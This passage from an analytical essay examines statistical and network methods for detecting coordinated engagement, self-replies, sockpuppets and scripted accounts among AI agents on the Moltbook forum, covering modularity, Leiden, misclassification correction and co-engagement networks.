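Weerasinghe and colleagues trained their detector on the number of likes and comments and on the timing and topics of the comments, but not on reciprocity. They compared pod posts with ordinary posts that had similar engagement. For pods that traded both comments and likes, the best model identified 87% of pod posts but also flagged 14% of ordinary ones. Generic praise such as "great", "nice" and "love" was among the strongest clues.

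A comment that ignores the post it answers may be part of a trade, but that clue would be much weaker on Moltbook, where such a comment is more likely to be just typical. Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2% of comments there were exact duplicates of templates. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a trained classifier to check whether comments supported, disagreed with or rephrased the posts they answered, and it detected none of these in 64.6% of cases.

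Human users also return engagement openly. *#TeamFollowBack* (Elmas, Randl and Attia, 2024) identified communities of "follow back" accounts from 12 countries, some with a clear political agenda. A classifier that used profile data and each account's immediate network had some success but struggled to find most of the accounts. Agents could behave similarly simply because their owners told them to be friendly and answer everyone who comments.

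### Pairs that keep replying to each other

A ring can be as small as two accounts. Suppose two agents have each written about 130 replies to the other over several weeks. An unweighted graph counts them as one mutual pair, the same as two agents that replied to each other once, so an analyst has to look at edge weights to find them. Such pairs seem to be unusual on Moltbook, where Zhang and colleagues found that most of the 30 pairs with the most interactions were one-way.

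Near-equal reply counts, like those between A and B in the five-account table, are as consistent with a conversation as with an agreement to trade replies. They could also come from two programs that are each set to answer every reply, and so continue until a rate limit or an owner stops them. Or one person may own both agents and be testing them on each other.

The location of the replies is more informative. A discussion tends to go deep in a few threads, with each reply responding to something in the previous one. Traded comments are more likely to appear directly under each new post by the other account, whatever the post's subject. If each agent comments within minutes of the other's posts and ignores similar posts by everyone else, a trade or a common owner becomes more likely. But this pattern can also occur innocently, when one agent follows another whose work is useful to it.

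Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues (2026), in *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities*, studied which kinds of language accompany lasting exchanges between pairs of agents. They sampled 4,434 Moltbook posts with 5 to 150 comments each, 50,338 comments in all, and had a language model label three kinds of language directed at the post's author: warmth, claims of shared experience, and explicit requests for a response. They then checked whether the author and at least one commenter repeatedly replied to each other.

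Requests for a response were most clearly linked to recurring exchanges. The odds of a recurring exchange were 2.2 times as high for posts with these requests (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 3.2), after adjustment for post length, number of comments and submolt. In a separate analysis of 28,650 author–commenter pairs, the odds ratio was 1.7. A simple keyword search for the same requests found no association, so the result depends on the model's judgment of what counts as a request. The two versions of the model-based labelling agreed on whether any of the three kinds of language was present in 71.4% of posts.

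The study is observational, and busier or more interesting threads may attract both requests and replies. Still, it suggests that lasting pairs could form without a hidden agreement, simply because one agent asks another to write back and it does. In one of the paper's examples, a commenter asks the post's author to reply with an update "so we can compare outcomes". But an offer to trade comments is also a request for a response, and the labels don't distinguish such offers from other requests. To find a trade, someone would have to read what the agents asked for and check whether the replies gave the other agent anything besides a higher comment count.

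## Self-replies and the share of engagement that comes from bots

An account can make its posts look busy by commenting on them itself. Such a self-reply is an edge from a node to itself, and the self-reply rate is the share of all comments that are self-replies. Which comments count depends on the edge rule. An author who answers a commenter on their own post makes a self-reply under the post-author rule, but not under the parent rule, which counts only comments directly under the account's own post or comment.

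Zhang and colleagues found a self-reply rate of 8.0% on Moltbook and identified 1,183 self-replying agents, about 4% of the accounts in their data. Eight percent of their 340,381 interactions is about 27,200, or an average of 23 per self-replying agent. They built their graph with the parent rule, so the 8.0% should leave out authors who were answering commenters, but the paper is inconsistent about this. It describes self-replies in one place as responses to an agent's "own content" and in another as comments on its own posts. The figure also covers only Moltbook's first nine days. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, counted 17.7 million comments on Moltbook by July 31, about fifty times as many as Zhang and colleagues had.

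Zerhoudi and colleagues found that authors commented in 8.6% of their own threads. This is close to the 8.0% but doesn't confirm it, because it is a share of threads rather than comments and includes authors who came back to answer someone.

### Why an agent replies to itself

The most ordinary reason for a self-reply is to continue a thread with a correction, an update or a second part. Around March 1, 2026, Moltbook gave agents another reason when it rewrote the file they regularly fetch and made replying to activity on their own posts the top priority. Under the post-author rule, agents that obeyed would raise the self-reply rate across the site without anyone trying to inflate a count. Zerhoudi and colleagues saw no such rise in the first days after the change, with post authors taking part in 13.1% of threads before it and 12.7% after.

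An agent may also fail to recognise its own post. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as "stateless across sessions by default". An agent that reads the feed in a new session may therefore have no record of what it posted earlier. Unless its software filters out its own posts, it can reply to one as if another account had written it.

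Related failures occur within a single session. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates an incident in which "Paul", an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, lost track of its identity. The researchers tried to reproduce the failure by putting up to 15 automated check-ins before a human's message, then scored whether the agent could still identify itself and the channel it was on. In *Bug Loop with Gemini Model*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the model kept replying to its own messages with no new input, and Google's staff escalated the report. Neither case involves Moltbook, so it remains unknown how often agents there reply to themselves by mistake.

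The remaining reason for self-replies is padding, where an account comments on its own post to raise the comment count. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 4,954 author "monologues" of at least five comments, which are the obvious place to look for it. The wording of the comments helps to tell the reasons apart. An agent that is continuing a thread will usually refer to the post as its own, whereas one that has failed to recognise its post will probably praise or question the author as if it were someone else. Padding can look like either, but it should be heaviest on the posts the owner most wants others to see.

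Zhang and colleagues use self-replies as one of four signals that a single operator controls several accounts. I think this is a mistake, since a self-reply involves only one account. They flagged 3,734 agents for showing at least one signal. Without self-replies, the number could be as low as 2,551, depending on how many of the 1,183 self-repliers also showed another signal. They also interpret the near-zero scores of self-replies as resistance from other agents. But the average comment in the same data scored only 0.15, or 0.08 if it mentioned cryptocurrency, so self-replies seem to have scored about as badly as comments in general.

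Many datasets can't be used to study self-replies because the researchers removed self-edges first, as Price and colleagues did. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) comes with two ready-made Moltbook graphs, one for each edge rule, and both exclude self-edges. Removing them makes sense when measuring reciprocity, because a self-edge is its own reverse and so always counts as reciprocated. Adding one self-edge for each of the 1,183 agents in Zhang and colleagues' data would raise reciprocity from 4.1% to 4.9% without any more exchanges between agents. It is better to remove self-replies from the graph but record how many each account made.

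### Merging accounts that share an owner

An operator with several accounts can inflate comment counts without any self-replies by having the accounts comment on one another. Merging all accounts known to share an owner into one node turns the comments between them into self-edges, which can then be counted. Owner-level self-engagement is the share of comments whose author and recipient have the same owner.

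Suppose a forum has ten accounts. One owner runs five of them, and five other people run one each. No account replies to itself. Each of the first owner's accounts comments twice on each of that owner's other four, which makes 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 comments.

| Comments from | To the owner's five accounts | To the five others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's five accounts | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| The five others | 5 | 7 | 12 |
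| Total | 45 | 15 | 60 |

The account-level self-reply rate is 0/60. If none of the other five replied to themselves either, the owner-level rate is 40/60, or 67%. The owner's accounts received 45 of the 60 comments, which makes them seem popular, but only five of those 45 came from anyone else.

Some internal engagement would occur by chance. If one of the owner's accounts picked other accounts at random, four of the nine possible targets would belong to the same owner, so about 44% of its comments would be internal. The actual share is 40/48, or 83%. On a forum with 10,000 accounts, the share expected by chance for the same owner would be 0.04%, so even a modest internal share would stand out. This baseline should also account for how many posts each account wrote.

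The owner may not mean to deceive anyone, but five is still a better measure of outside interest than 45.

Sockpuppets, accounts whose owner also controls at least one other, have a long history on human forums. *An Army of Me* (2017) studied them in nine discussion communities. Pairs with the same owner were more likely than random pairs of ordinary users to post at the same time and in the same discussion, but they did not always support each other. A count of internal engagement should include arguments as well as praise, because a staged argument makes a thread look just as lively.

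Li attributes the four accounts that flooded Moltbook (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) to one human controller, partly because of a recurring 12-second gap between their comments. Each account wrote between 3.5% and 11.4% of the comments in his sample, so merging them produces a single participant with 32.4%. EnronEnjoyer, MilkMan and SlimeZone also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. Those three posts drew 5,553 comments in total, and any that came from the same four accounts would count as self-engagement after merging.

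It is hard to know which accounts to merge. Owners claim their Moltbook agents through an X account, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X handles linked to agents. Only eight handles had more than one agent, but this doesn't support the paper's conclusion that there are "no bot farms", because Moltbook's one-agent rule gave anyone who wanted fifty agents a reason to use fifty handles. Of the handles, 71.1% had a default picture and no biography, as throwaway accounts would, but so would the accounts of people who joined X only to claim an agent. Mukherjee and colleagues are more careful, and don't treat a claimed agent as authentic or an unclaimed one as suspicious.

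Merging agents by declared owner gives a minimum for self-engagement. Analysts can also infer common ownership from names, timing or text, but every wrong merge counts real outside engagement as self-engagement.

### The bot engagement and bot exposure ratios

Another approach is to ask how much of an account's engagement involves bots. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, define two ratios:

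bot engagement ratio = outgoing interactions with bots / all outgoing interactions

bot exposure ratio = incoming interactions from bots / all incoming interactions

The engagement and exposure ratios are calculated separately for likes and follows. A person who gives 20 likes, 6 of them to bots, has an engagement ratio of 30% for likes. If that person receives 10 likes, 5 of them from bots, their exposure ratio for likes is 50%.

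The data came from a five-day experiment on DartPost, a social platform built for research. The experimenters recruited 225 people in the United States, 86 of whom actively took part, and added 80 bots, split evenly among four simulated influence campaigns. The campaigns promoted positions on the government's COVID-19 response, a wealth tax, Medicare and genetically modified food. The bots had learned to win people over while avoiding an automatic detector through reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Each campaign started with five active bots and brought in others when the detector suspended some. Every day, participants reported the accounts they suspected, and nobody told them whether they were right.

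La Gatta and colleagues used the ratios to explain how well these people spotted bots. Participants who gave a larger share of their likes and follows to bots identified bots more accurately, as did those who received a larger share of their likes from bots. The share of follows received from bots made no detectable difference. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that a like leads people to inspect the bot's profile, whereas a follow produces one notification and is easily forgotten.

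Contact with bots may teach people to recognise them, but the experiment didn't assign participants to different levels of contact. Participants could earn a bonus for accurate reports, so those keenest to find bots might have followed suspicious accounts to watch them. Either way, a high ratio was associated with better detection and was not a sign of guilt. Using the exposure ratio as evidence against an account would be especially unfair, because nobody controls who likes their posts.

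### When every account is a bot

Moltbook accounts are all supposed to be bots, so both ratios equal 1 for every account that has any interactions. The ratios are informative only if an analyst replaces "bot" with a narrower group.

The group can be the accounts of a single owner. In the ten-account example, the owner's accounts send 83% of their comments to the group, and 89% of the comments they receive come from it. The five independent accounts send 42% (5/12) of their comments to the group, and 53% (8/15) of the comments they receive come from it. The independent accounts have done nothing wrong, but their figures are high because one owner dominates the forum. An account's ratio can suggest a connection only when compared with the group's share of posts and comments.

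Another choice is to use accounts that a detector has flagged. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) flagged 115,232 of 174,458 Moltbook agents, or 66.1%, as "puppets" because they showed at least one of four signals. With a label that broad, an agent that picked its partners at random would have an engagement ratio of about 66%. Most of the flags came from bursts of posts less than a second apart and from duplicated content. Bursts are good evidence of automation, but Moltbook agents are expected to be automated.

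Scripted accounts, which repeat fixed text instead of responding to what they read, are a more useful group. In Zhang and colleagues' data, one text associated with the agent botcrong appears 10,637 times, and the agent wrote 15,515 comments in all. An analyst can define such accounts by their share of exact duplicates without knowing who owns them, but this definition misses accounts that vary their wording. Li describes one, ClaudeOpenBot, that posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours, a median of 2.2 seconds apart, and suggests that it belonged to an operation with diverse prompt templates.

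### Correcting for wrong labels

La Gatta and colleagues knew which accounts were bots because the experimenters ran them. On Moltbook, the labels come from a classifier whose errors can easily be larger than the share being measured.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 comments, or 5%, come from scripted accounts. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80%, so it correctly labels 400 of those 500 as scripted. Its false positive rate is 5%, so it also labels 475 of the other 9,500 as scripted. The measured share is therefore 875 of 10,000, or 8.75%, and more than half of the comments counted in it are false positives.

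With true share p, sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the measured share m is:

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Here that is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), which recovers the true 5%. The result is very sensitive to f. If the real false positive rate were 3%, the same measurement would imply a true share of 7.5%, and at 7% it would imply 2.4%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. To account for this sensitivity, it repeatedly resampled both the papers and the estimated error rates, so the resulting interval reflects uncertainty in both.

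The formula can also give a negative estimate, which is impossible for a share. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens when the measured share is below the false positive rate. In this example, a measured 4% would give −1.3%, most likely because the assumed f is too high or the sample is too small.

The correction assumes that s and f are known and are the same for all comments. Comparing two groups is somewhat safer, because the f added to both measured shares cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Errors still multiply the true gap by s − f, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows for a different application. If scripted accounts produce 5% of one group's engagement and 25% of another's, the measured shares are 8.75% and 23.75%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. This holds only if the error rates are the same in both groups.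 A classifier that flags accounts for posting a lot will wrongly flag busy accounts more often, and could create a gap where none exists.

The error rates must also be for the same unit as the share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns against mixing units. On a forum, researchers usually test a classifier on accounts but want a share of comments. Suppose the classifier catches eight of ten scripted accounts, but the two it misses write half of the scripted comments. Its sensitivity is 80% for accounts but only 50% for comments. The measured share becomes 7.25%, and correcting it with the 80% figure gives 3% instead of the true 5%. Mixing units is a serious risk on Moltbook, where a few accounts write so many of the comments.

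The formula doesn't correct a single account's ratio either. Errors average out over thousands of targets, but an agent may have only three regular partners. If it divides its comments equally among them and the classifier wrongly flags one, the agent's engagement ratio rises from 0% to 33%.

Finally, s and f must be estimated on accounts whose true type is known. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) criticises researchers who measured the share of bots on Twitter by counting the accounts a classifier labelled as bots, without checking the labels. A classifier contains an assumption about how common bots are, so the count partly reflects that assumption. *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (2018) suggests estimating the error rate on labelled data held back from training, but warns that the estimate can be very uncertain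 if the sample is small.

Moltbook has no such reference set for puppets. The researchers who flagged 66.1% of its agents checked 200 of the flagged accounts by hand and judged 94% of them correct. This gives the precision, the share of flags that are right, but the formula needs s and f. Precision still allows a rough lower bound on the false positive rate. If 6% of the 115,232 flags are wrong, about 6,900 ordinary accounts were flagged. At most, all 59,226 unflagged accounts were ordinary too, so the false positive rate was at least 6,900 out of about 66,100, or 10%. The paper calls its 66.1% a lower bound because the detectors miss some puppets, but removing the wrong flags reduces that bound to about 62%.

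## Community detection and what a dense cluster shows

Community detection divides the accounts in a graph into groups whose members have more edges with one another than a baseline predicts. It needs only the graph, whereas calculating engagement and exposure ratios also requires a list of suspect accounts.

### Modularity

The usual score for such a division is modularity. The analyst first drops the direction of the edges, so that a node's degree is the number of edges that touch it. For a graph with L edges, modularity is

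Q = sum over all groups of [ e/L − γ × (d/2L)² ]

where e is the number of edges inside a group and d is the sum of its members' degrees. The first term is the share of all edges that fall inside the group. The second, without γ, is the share to expect if someone rewired the edges at random and every account kept its degree. The resolution parameter γ is normally 1. Raising it penalises large groups, so the best division has more and smaller ones.

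Suppose accounts 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, accounts 4, 5 and 6 form another, and an edge between 3 and 4 joins them. The graph has seven edges. Each triangle contains three of them and has degrees that add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179 to the modularity, Q. Treating the triangles as separate groups gives a Q of 0.357, compared with 0 when all six accounts are in one group.

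At γ = 2 the two triangles score −0.143, although they are still the best division. Scores at different resolutions are therefore not comparable.

### How Louvain and Leiden search for groups

A large graph can be divided into groups in far too many ways to check them all. Most studies of Moltbook use a shortcut called the Louvain method, introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008). Every account starts in its own group. The algorithm then moves each account in turn to the neighbouring group that raises modularity most, or leaves it in place if no move raises modularity.

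At γ = 1, merging two groups with x edges between them changes modularity by x/L − d₁d₂/(2L²). In the example, account 1 gains 1/7 − 4/98 = 0.102 by joining account 2, but only 1/7 − 6/98 = 0.082 by joining account 3, which has an extra edge, so it joins account 2. Account 3 has edges to both of them and joins next, for a gain of 0.163. After another round, both triangles are complete. The algorithm then collapses each group into a single node and repeats on the smaller graph. Merging the triangles would change modularity by 1/7 − 49/98 = −0.357, so the algorithm stops.

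Louvain's result can depend on the order in which it visits the accounts. More seriously, it can move the one account that held a group together into another group. The accounts left behind may each still fit the old group well enough to stay, even though no path inside it connects the two halves. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. An analyst who trusted a disconnected community could accuse two sets of accounts of acting together when nothing links them directly.

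The Leiden method, an alternative to Louvain, adds a refinement step. Before collapsing a group, it checks whether the group should be split into better-connected parts, which later rounds can move separately. Leiden guarantees that every community is connected, and on real networks it ran up to 20 times faster than Louvain.

### The Moltbook communities

| Graph | Resolution | Communities | Modularity |
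|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues, shared submolts (strongest tenth of ties) | 2 | 79 | 0.653 |
| Price and colleagues, shared submolts with at most 100 members | 1 | 99 | 0.900 |
| Price and colleagues, comments | 2 | 56 | 0.299 |
| Holtz, replies | probably 1 | 14 | 0.303 |

Price and colleagues interpret the score of 0.653 as strong community structure, but much of it comes from the projection, which makes every small submolt a dense group whether or not its members reply to each other. The score of 0.900 has the same cause. Ninety-nine completely separate groups of equal weight would score 1 − 1/99, or 0.99. These scores show that agents post in different submolts, as expected on a forum organized by topic.

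The 79 communities also vary widely in size. One contains 7,291 of the 9,999 agents, and the median community has four. The communities may partly reflect which ties the researchers happened to keep when they thinned the graph. The weakest ties, all of equal weight, connect the millions of pairs of agents that share only m/general, the largest submolt. Removing all of these ties would have left thousands of agents that posted nowhere else with no ties. Only 192 agents ended up without ties, so the researchers must have kept some of the weakest ties and dropped others.

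The comment graph shows more about who responds to whom. Its communities are more balanced, with the largest containing 1,791 of 14,067 accounts, but 69.6% of its edges run between communities. Its modularity score of 0.299 may not be comparable to the 0.303 that Holtz found, even though the numbers are close. If Holtz used the usual resolution of 1, the two scores are on different scales, and the 56 groups that Price and colleagues found would score at least 0.317 at that resolution.

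The number of communities depends heavily on the method, so it can't be used as a count of operators or colluding groups. Price and colleagues chose γ = 2 because the default gave them a few huge groups, and they recommend trying a range of values in future work. Li and colleagues found 18 communities with one algorithm and 109 with another in the same Moltbook graph.

### High modularity without groups

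Researchers often treat a modularity above 0.3 or 0.4 as a sign of real groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, mention this rule of thumb but warn that the score is meaningful only when compared with scores from random graphs. Suppose 100 accounts form a circle and each comments only on the next. There are no groups, since every account is in the same position, but cutting the circle into ten arcs of ten accounts gives a modularity of 10 × (9/100 − (20/200)²) = 0.80.

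*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* shows that random graphs can also have high modularity. Some accounts in a random graph happen to have more edges with one another than expected, and an algorithm that searches a vast number of divisions for the highest score tends to group those accounts together. The right comparison for a reply graph's score is therefore the best score the same algorithm finds in randomized graphs.

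Hou and Ji made this comparison for Moltbook, using the same degree-preserving rewiring they applied to triples of accounts. The real graph had substantially higher modularity than the rewired graphs, and its communities were more equal in size. A few very busy or popular accounts therefore don't explain the groups.

That still leaves many innocent explanations, because rewiring also ignores language, topic and time. It can link an agent that writes only in Chinese to one that writes only in English, or link two agents that were never active on the same day. The largest topic that Price and colleagues found in Moltbook posts consisted of 644 posts in Chinese. Language alone can produce strong communities. Blondel and colleagues tested Louvain on the calls of 2.6 million Belgian mobile phone customers. It found 36 communities with more than 10,000 members, which nobody had organised, and in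 35 of them over 85% of customers spoke the same language.

A stricter null model would swap edges only between accounts that use the same language and are active on the same day. Groups that still stood out against this model would be better evidence of coordination, though a shared interest could also explain them.

### Fourteen accounts promoting Nano

One cluster in the shared-submolt graph looks a lot like a coordinated campaign. Price and colleagues took the 100 agents with the highest weighted degree, removed the weaker half of their ties and ran the Leiden algorithm on the rest. This produced five communities, with a modularity of 0.39 at resolution 1. One consists of 14 accounts that all promote the cryptocurrency Nano (XNO), and almost every pair shares a tie. Price and colleagues don't say who runs these accounts.

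The accounts' names, such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot, suggest a common plan, and so does where they posted. With the weights Price and colleagues used, an agent's weighted degree is the number of submolts where it posted alongside others. The top 100 by this measure are therefore the agents that posted most widely, on a forum where most agents posted in only one submolt. It is odd that 14 of them advocate the same currency in the same narrow set of submolts.

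The density of the cluster is much weaker evidence, because fourteen strangers could have produced it. If fourteen agents each post once in the same submolt, they have all 91 possible ties. Sharing several submolts is less likely by chance, but anyone who wants to promote a cryptocurrency will look for the submolts about cryptocurrency. People who own Nano gain if its price rises, so they have a reason to promote it without being asked. Someone who sets up an agent to promote Nano may well put "XNO" in its name.

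The fourteen accounts could also belong to fourteen real owners who planned a campaign in a chat group. That would be coordination, but unlike one owner running all fourteen accounts, it would not misrepresent how many people support Nano.

Other data could help distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues found 141 accounts named "coalition_node_" followed by a number between 001 and 200. Such names suggest that a script registered the accounts, and the two Nano names above are not nearly as regular. Identical text is another clue, but only where independent authors would have written something different. Zhang and colleagues describe 2,411 identical posts under 136 names as the largest coordinated operation in their data. The text was a command for minting a token called CLAW. Anyone who wanted the token had to use that format, so strangers would have produced identical posts too. Posts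 arguing for Nano have no required format, so identical wording there would be much more suspicious.

It would also help to know how many of the 14 accounts wrote most of the 172 posts that Price and colleagues found in their Nano topic. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied later Moltbook posts that made strong claims about AI agents as a group. These claims seemed to be a common response to news events, but two of the 227 authors had written 44% of them. If one or two accounts wrote most of the Nano posts, the campaign is smaller than a cluster of 14 suggests. Comments among the 14 would also show whether they raise one another's visibility, which we can't tell from the submolts they share.

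The basic difficulty is that the graph doesn't record who owns each agent. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared communities found by popular algorithms with groups known from other data, and questions whether a graph's structure alone can reveal hidden attributes of its members.

### Small rings can disappear

Modularity also misses groups that are plainly there. Suppose two groups have l internal edges each. One edge joins them, and each has one more edge to the rest of the graph, so the degrees in each group add up to 2l + 2. At γ = 1, merging two groups raises modularity when they have more edges between them than expected. The expected number is the product of their degree sums divided by 2L, so the groups merge if

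1 > (2l + 2)² / 2L

which simplifies to l + 1 < √(L/2). In a large graph the 1 hardly matters, so the groups merge when each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal edges. Fortunato and Barthélemy call this the resolution limit. It arises because the expected number of edges between two small groups in a large graph is below one. A single edge then exceeds the expectation, however dense the groups are.

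The comment graph of Price and colleagues has 108,512 undirected edges, so the limit is about 233 edges. A ring of 20 accounts that all comment on one another has only 190. If one edge joins two such rings, modularity is higher when they are counted as one community. One edge would also be enough to merge such a ring with any other group whose degrees add up to less than about 568.

This calculation uses γ = 1 and counts each pair of accounts once. Price and colleagues used γ = 2 and counted every comment, and both choices help small rings remain separate communities. At γ = 2 the limit falls to about 165 edges, so the ring of 20 would remain separate but a ring of 18, with 153 edges, would not. Counting every comment increases a ring's weight. With about 192,000 comments in the graph, the limit at γ = 1 is roughly 310 comments, and twenty accounts that each comment once on all the others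 exceed it with 380.

Most rings also have more than two edges to the outside, which makes them more likely to be merged into a larger community. Suppose the ring of 20 has 200 edges to other accounts, so its degrees add up to 580. At γ = 1 in the unweighted graph, the expected number of edges between the ring and a group whose degrees add up to 10,000 is 580 × 10,000 / 217,024, or about 26.7. If 27 of the ring's 200 outside edges go to that group, merging the two raises modularity. An operator could therefore hide a ring by having its members comment on one popular set of authors. The same could happen unintentionally if the members simply comment on posts they find in the "hot" feed.

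Analysts can look for rings hidden inside larger communities by keeping Louvain's intermediate results. Blondel and colleagues ran Louvain on a circle of 30 fully connected groups of five. The first pass found all 30 groups, and the second merged them in pairs because that raised modularity from 0.876 to 0.888. Analysts can also run community detection again inside each community. When Fortunato and Barthélemy did this for a network of yeast genes, 9 communities became 57. They caution that this ignores edges to the rest of the graph, so it may not find the right subgroups.

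A third option is to replace modularity with the Constant Potts Model, which Leiden can also optimise. It compares the density inside each group with a fixed threshold instead of a prediction that depends on the size of the whole graph. With a threshold of 0.5, a fully connected ring of 20 stands out equally well in a graph of a thousand edges or a million. Using Leiden with modularity does not remove the resolution limit, which Traag and colleagues point out is a separate problem from badly connected communities.

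### When the groups change from run to run

Even where modularity can separate the groups, many different divisions may score almost equally well. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) considers a graph with 20 groups of similar size and few edges between them. Merging two of the groups lowers modularity by at most 0.005. If the graph is connected, there are at least 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways to combine the groups, and many of these score close to the best. The number of ways grows exponentially with the number of groups, so the best division can be less certain in a graph with clearer structure.

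One run might therefore place a suspect account with the Nano promoters and another might not. *Beyond Direct Retweets* (2026), a study of Italian tweets about COVID-19, dealt with this by running Leiden repeatedly and at several resolutions. For detecting collusion, the most useful result of repeated runs is how often each pair of accounts ends up in the same group. A pair grouped together in 98 of 100 runs is a far better lead than one grouped together in 55. *Selecting representative community partitions under modularity degeneracy* (2026) proposes a way to choose one typical division from many. That is useful for drawing a map of a forum, but it could hide disagreement between runs about which group an accused account belongs to.

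Stability is not evidence of coordination either. The Belgian language communities would probably be very stable.

### Stochastic block models

A stochastic block model assumes that every account belongs to a hidden group and that the probability of an edge between two accounts depends only on their groups. The analyst then looks for the grouping that makes the observed graph most probable.

The six accounts in the two triangles have 15 possible edges between them, of which seven are present. If all six belong to one group with an edge probability of 7/15, the probability of getting exactly this graph is about 0.003%. If each triangle is its own group, with an edge probability of 1 inside each group and 1/9 between them, the probability is 4.3%, about 1,400 times as high. Adding groups never makes the best fit worse, so a good method also penalises complexity. Otherwise it would find groups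 in random graphs, as modularity does.

The main advantage of a block model for detecting collusion is that it can group accounts that have no edges among themselves. The four accounts that flooded Moltbook wrote to very many others. If they never commented on one another, modularity would give no particular reason to group them, but a block model could do so because they all comment on the rest of the forum at the same high rate. The simplest block model also tends to separate busy accounts from quiet ones, so an analyst would usually need one that corrects for degree.

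Good and colleagues suggest generative models like these as one way to reduce the problems with modularity, though they note that several likelihood-based methods also have resolution limits. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) compares 16 methods, some of which find too many groups and others too few, and cites a proof that no method can be best for every graph. If a suspected ring appears under only one method, the analyst should check whether that method tends to find groups that aren't there.

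### Defences against fake accounts

Researchers on human social networks faced the same difficulty when they tried to stop Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many false identities. Defences such as SybilGuard and SybilLimit relied on the friendship graph. An attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to each other, but a link to an honest user needs that user's consent. The false accounts should therefore have few links to honest users, so a random walk from a trusted account should rarely reach them.

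Honest users can be as hard to reach as fake ones. In the two triangles, a random walk that starts at account 1 has only a one in six chance of being in the other triangle after two steps. The chance is the same whether accounts 4, 5 and 6 are fake or are three honest friends who know only one outsider. In 2010 Bimal Viswanath and colleagues showed that these defences, despite their different designs, work largely by finding the community around the trusted account. The defences perform badly when honest users form tight communities of their own, as people usually do.

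The defences would be even weaker on a reply graph, because nobody needs permission to comment. An operator can create thousands of edges to honest accounts in an afternoon. Counting an edge only when the honest account replies would make these edges harder to get, but perhaps not by much on a forum where agents comment on whatever the feed shows them.

*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes a registry where AI agents endorse one another. To find false identities, it groups agents whose sets of endorsers have a similarity of at least 0.8, using a version of Jaccard similarity. Ordinary Jaccard similarity is the number of endorsers two agents share divided by the number of distinct endorsers they have between them. If two agents have ten endorsers each and share nine, it is 9/11, or 0.82. If they share eight, it is 8/12, or 0.67. An operator could therefore avoid the threshold by changing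 two endorsers per agent. Two honest specialists endorsed by the same ten clients would score 1. The registry also penalises agents with endorsements from fewer than three fields, which makes fraud harder but disadvantages specialists. The paper leaves open how well these thresholds would work under attack.

Accounts with one owner may also form no cluster. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) looks for people who run many cryptocurrency wallets while posing as separate users. A shared source of funds links these wallets, but an owner can hide the link by moving the money through an exchange, so the paper compares what the wallets do instead of whom they pay. Links are easier to hide on a forum, where an operator only has to stop its accounts from replying to one another.

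## Acting on the same targets at the same time

An operator can stop its accounts from replying to one another, but they must all act on a post to promote it. A reply graph records those actions only as separate edges to the post's author. In a co-engagement network, the nodes are accounts, and an edge directly links two accounts that acted on the same targets. As Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi note in *Setting the clock* (2026), such a network can connect users who have never interacted.

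### Linking accounts through shared targets

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method most researchers build on and applied it to campaigns about US elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrencies. The analyst picks an action that allied accounts might share, such as commenting on the same post, and lists every instance. This list forms a bipartite graph of accounts and targets, much like the earlier graph of agents and submolts. Projecting the graph onto the accounts links any two that share a target. The analyst then gives more weight to rare targets, removes weak links and inspects the groups that remain.

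Suppose 90 of a forum's 100 accounts comment on post 1, which is at the top of the feed, and four comment on each of the other posts. Account F comments on posts 1, 2 and 3, G on posts 1, 2 and 4, and H on posts 1, 5 and 6. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 0 for accounts with no targets in common and 1 for accounts with identical targets. If every post has equal weight, the similarity is 2/3 for F and G, which share two of their three posts, and 1/3 for F and H, which share only post 1.

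A common weight for a target is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that acted on the target. Post 1 gets a weight of 0.75 and the others get 3.26. The similarity of F and G becomes (0.75² + 3.26²) / (0.75² + 2 × 3.26²), or 0.51, while that of F and H drops to 0.03. Weighting makes the tie between F and G twenty times as strong as the tie between F and H, up from twice as strong.

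Post 1 still links 4,005 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so the weak links must be removed. In a study of accounts that retweeted the same tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% of links and treated each connected set of accounts as a group. For cryptocurrency tweets, they used 30-minute intervals as the targets, so accounts were similar if they tweeted in the same intervals. They caution that the method does not show what a group intends or whether its accounts are authentic.

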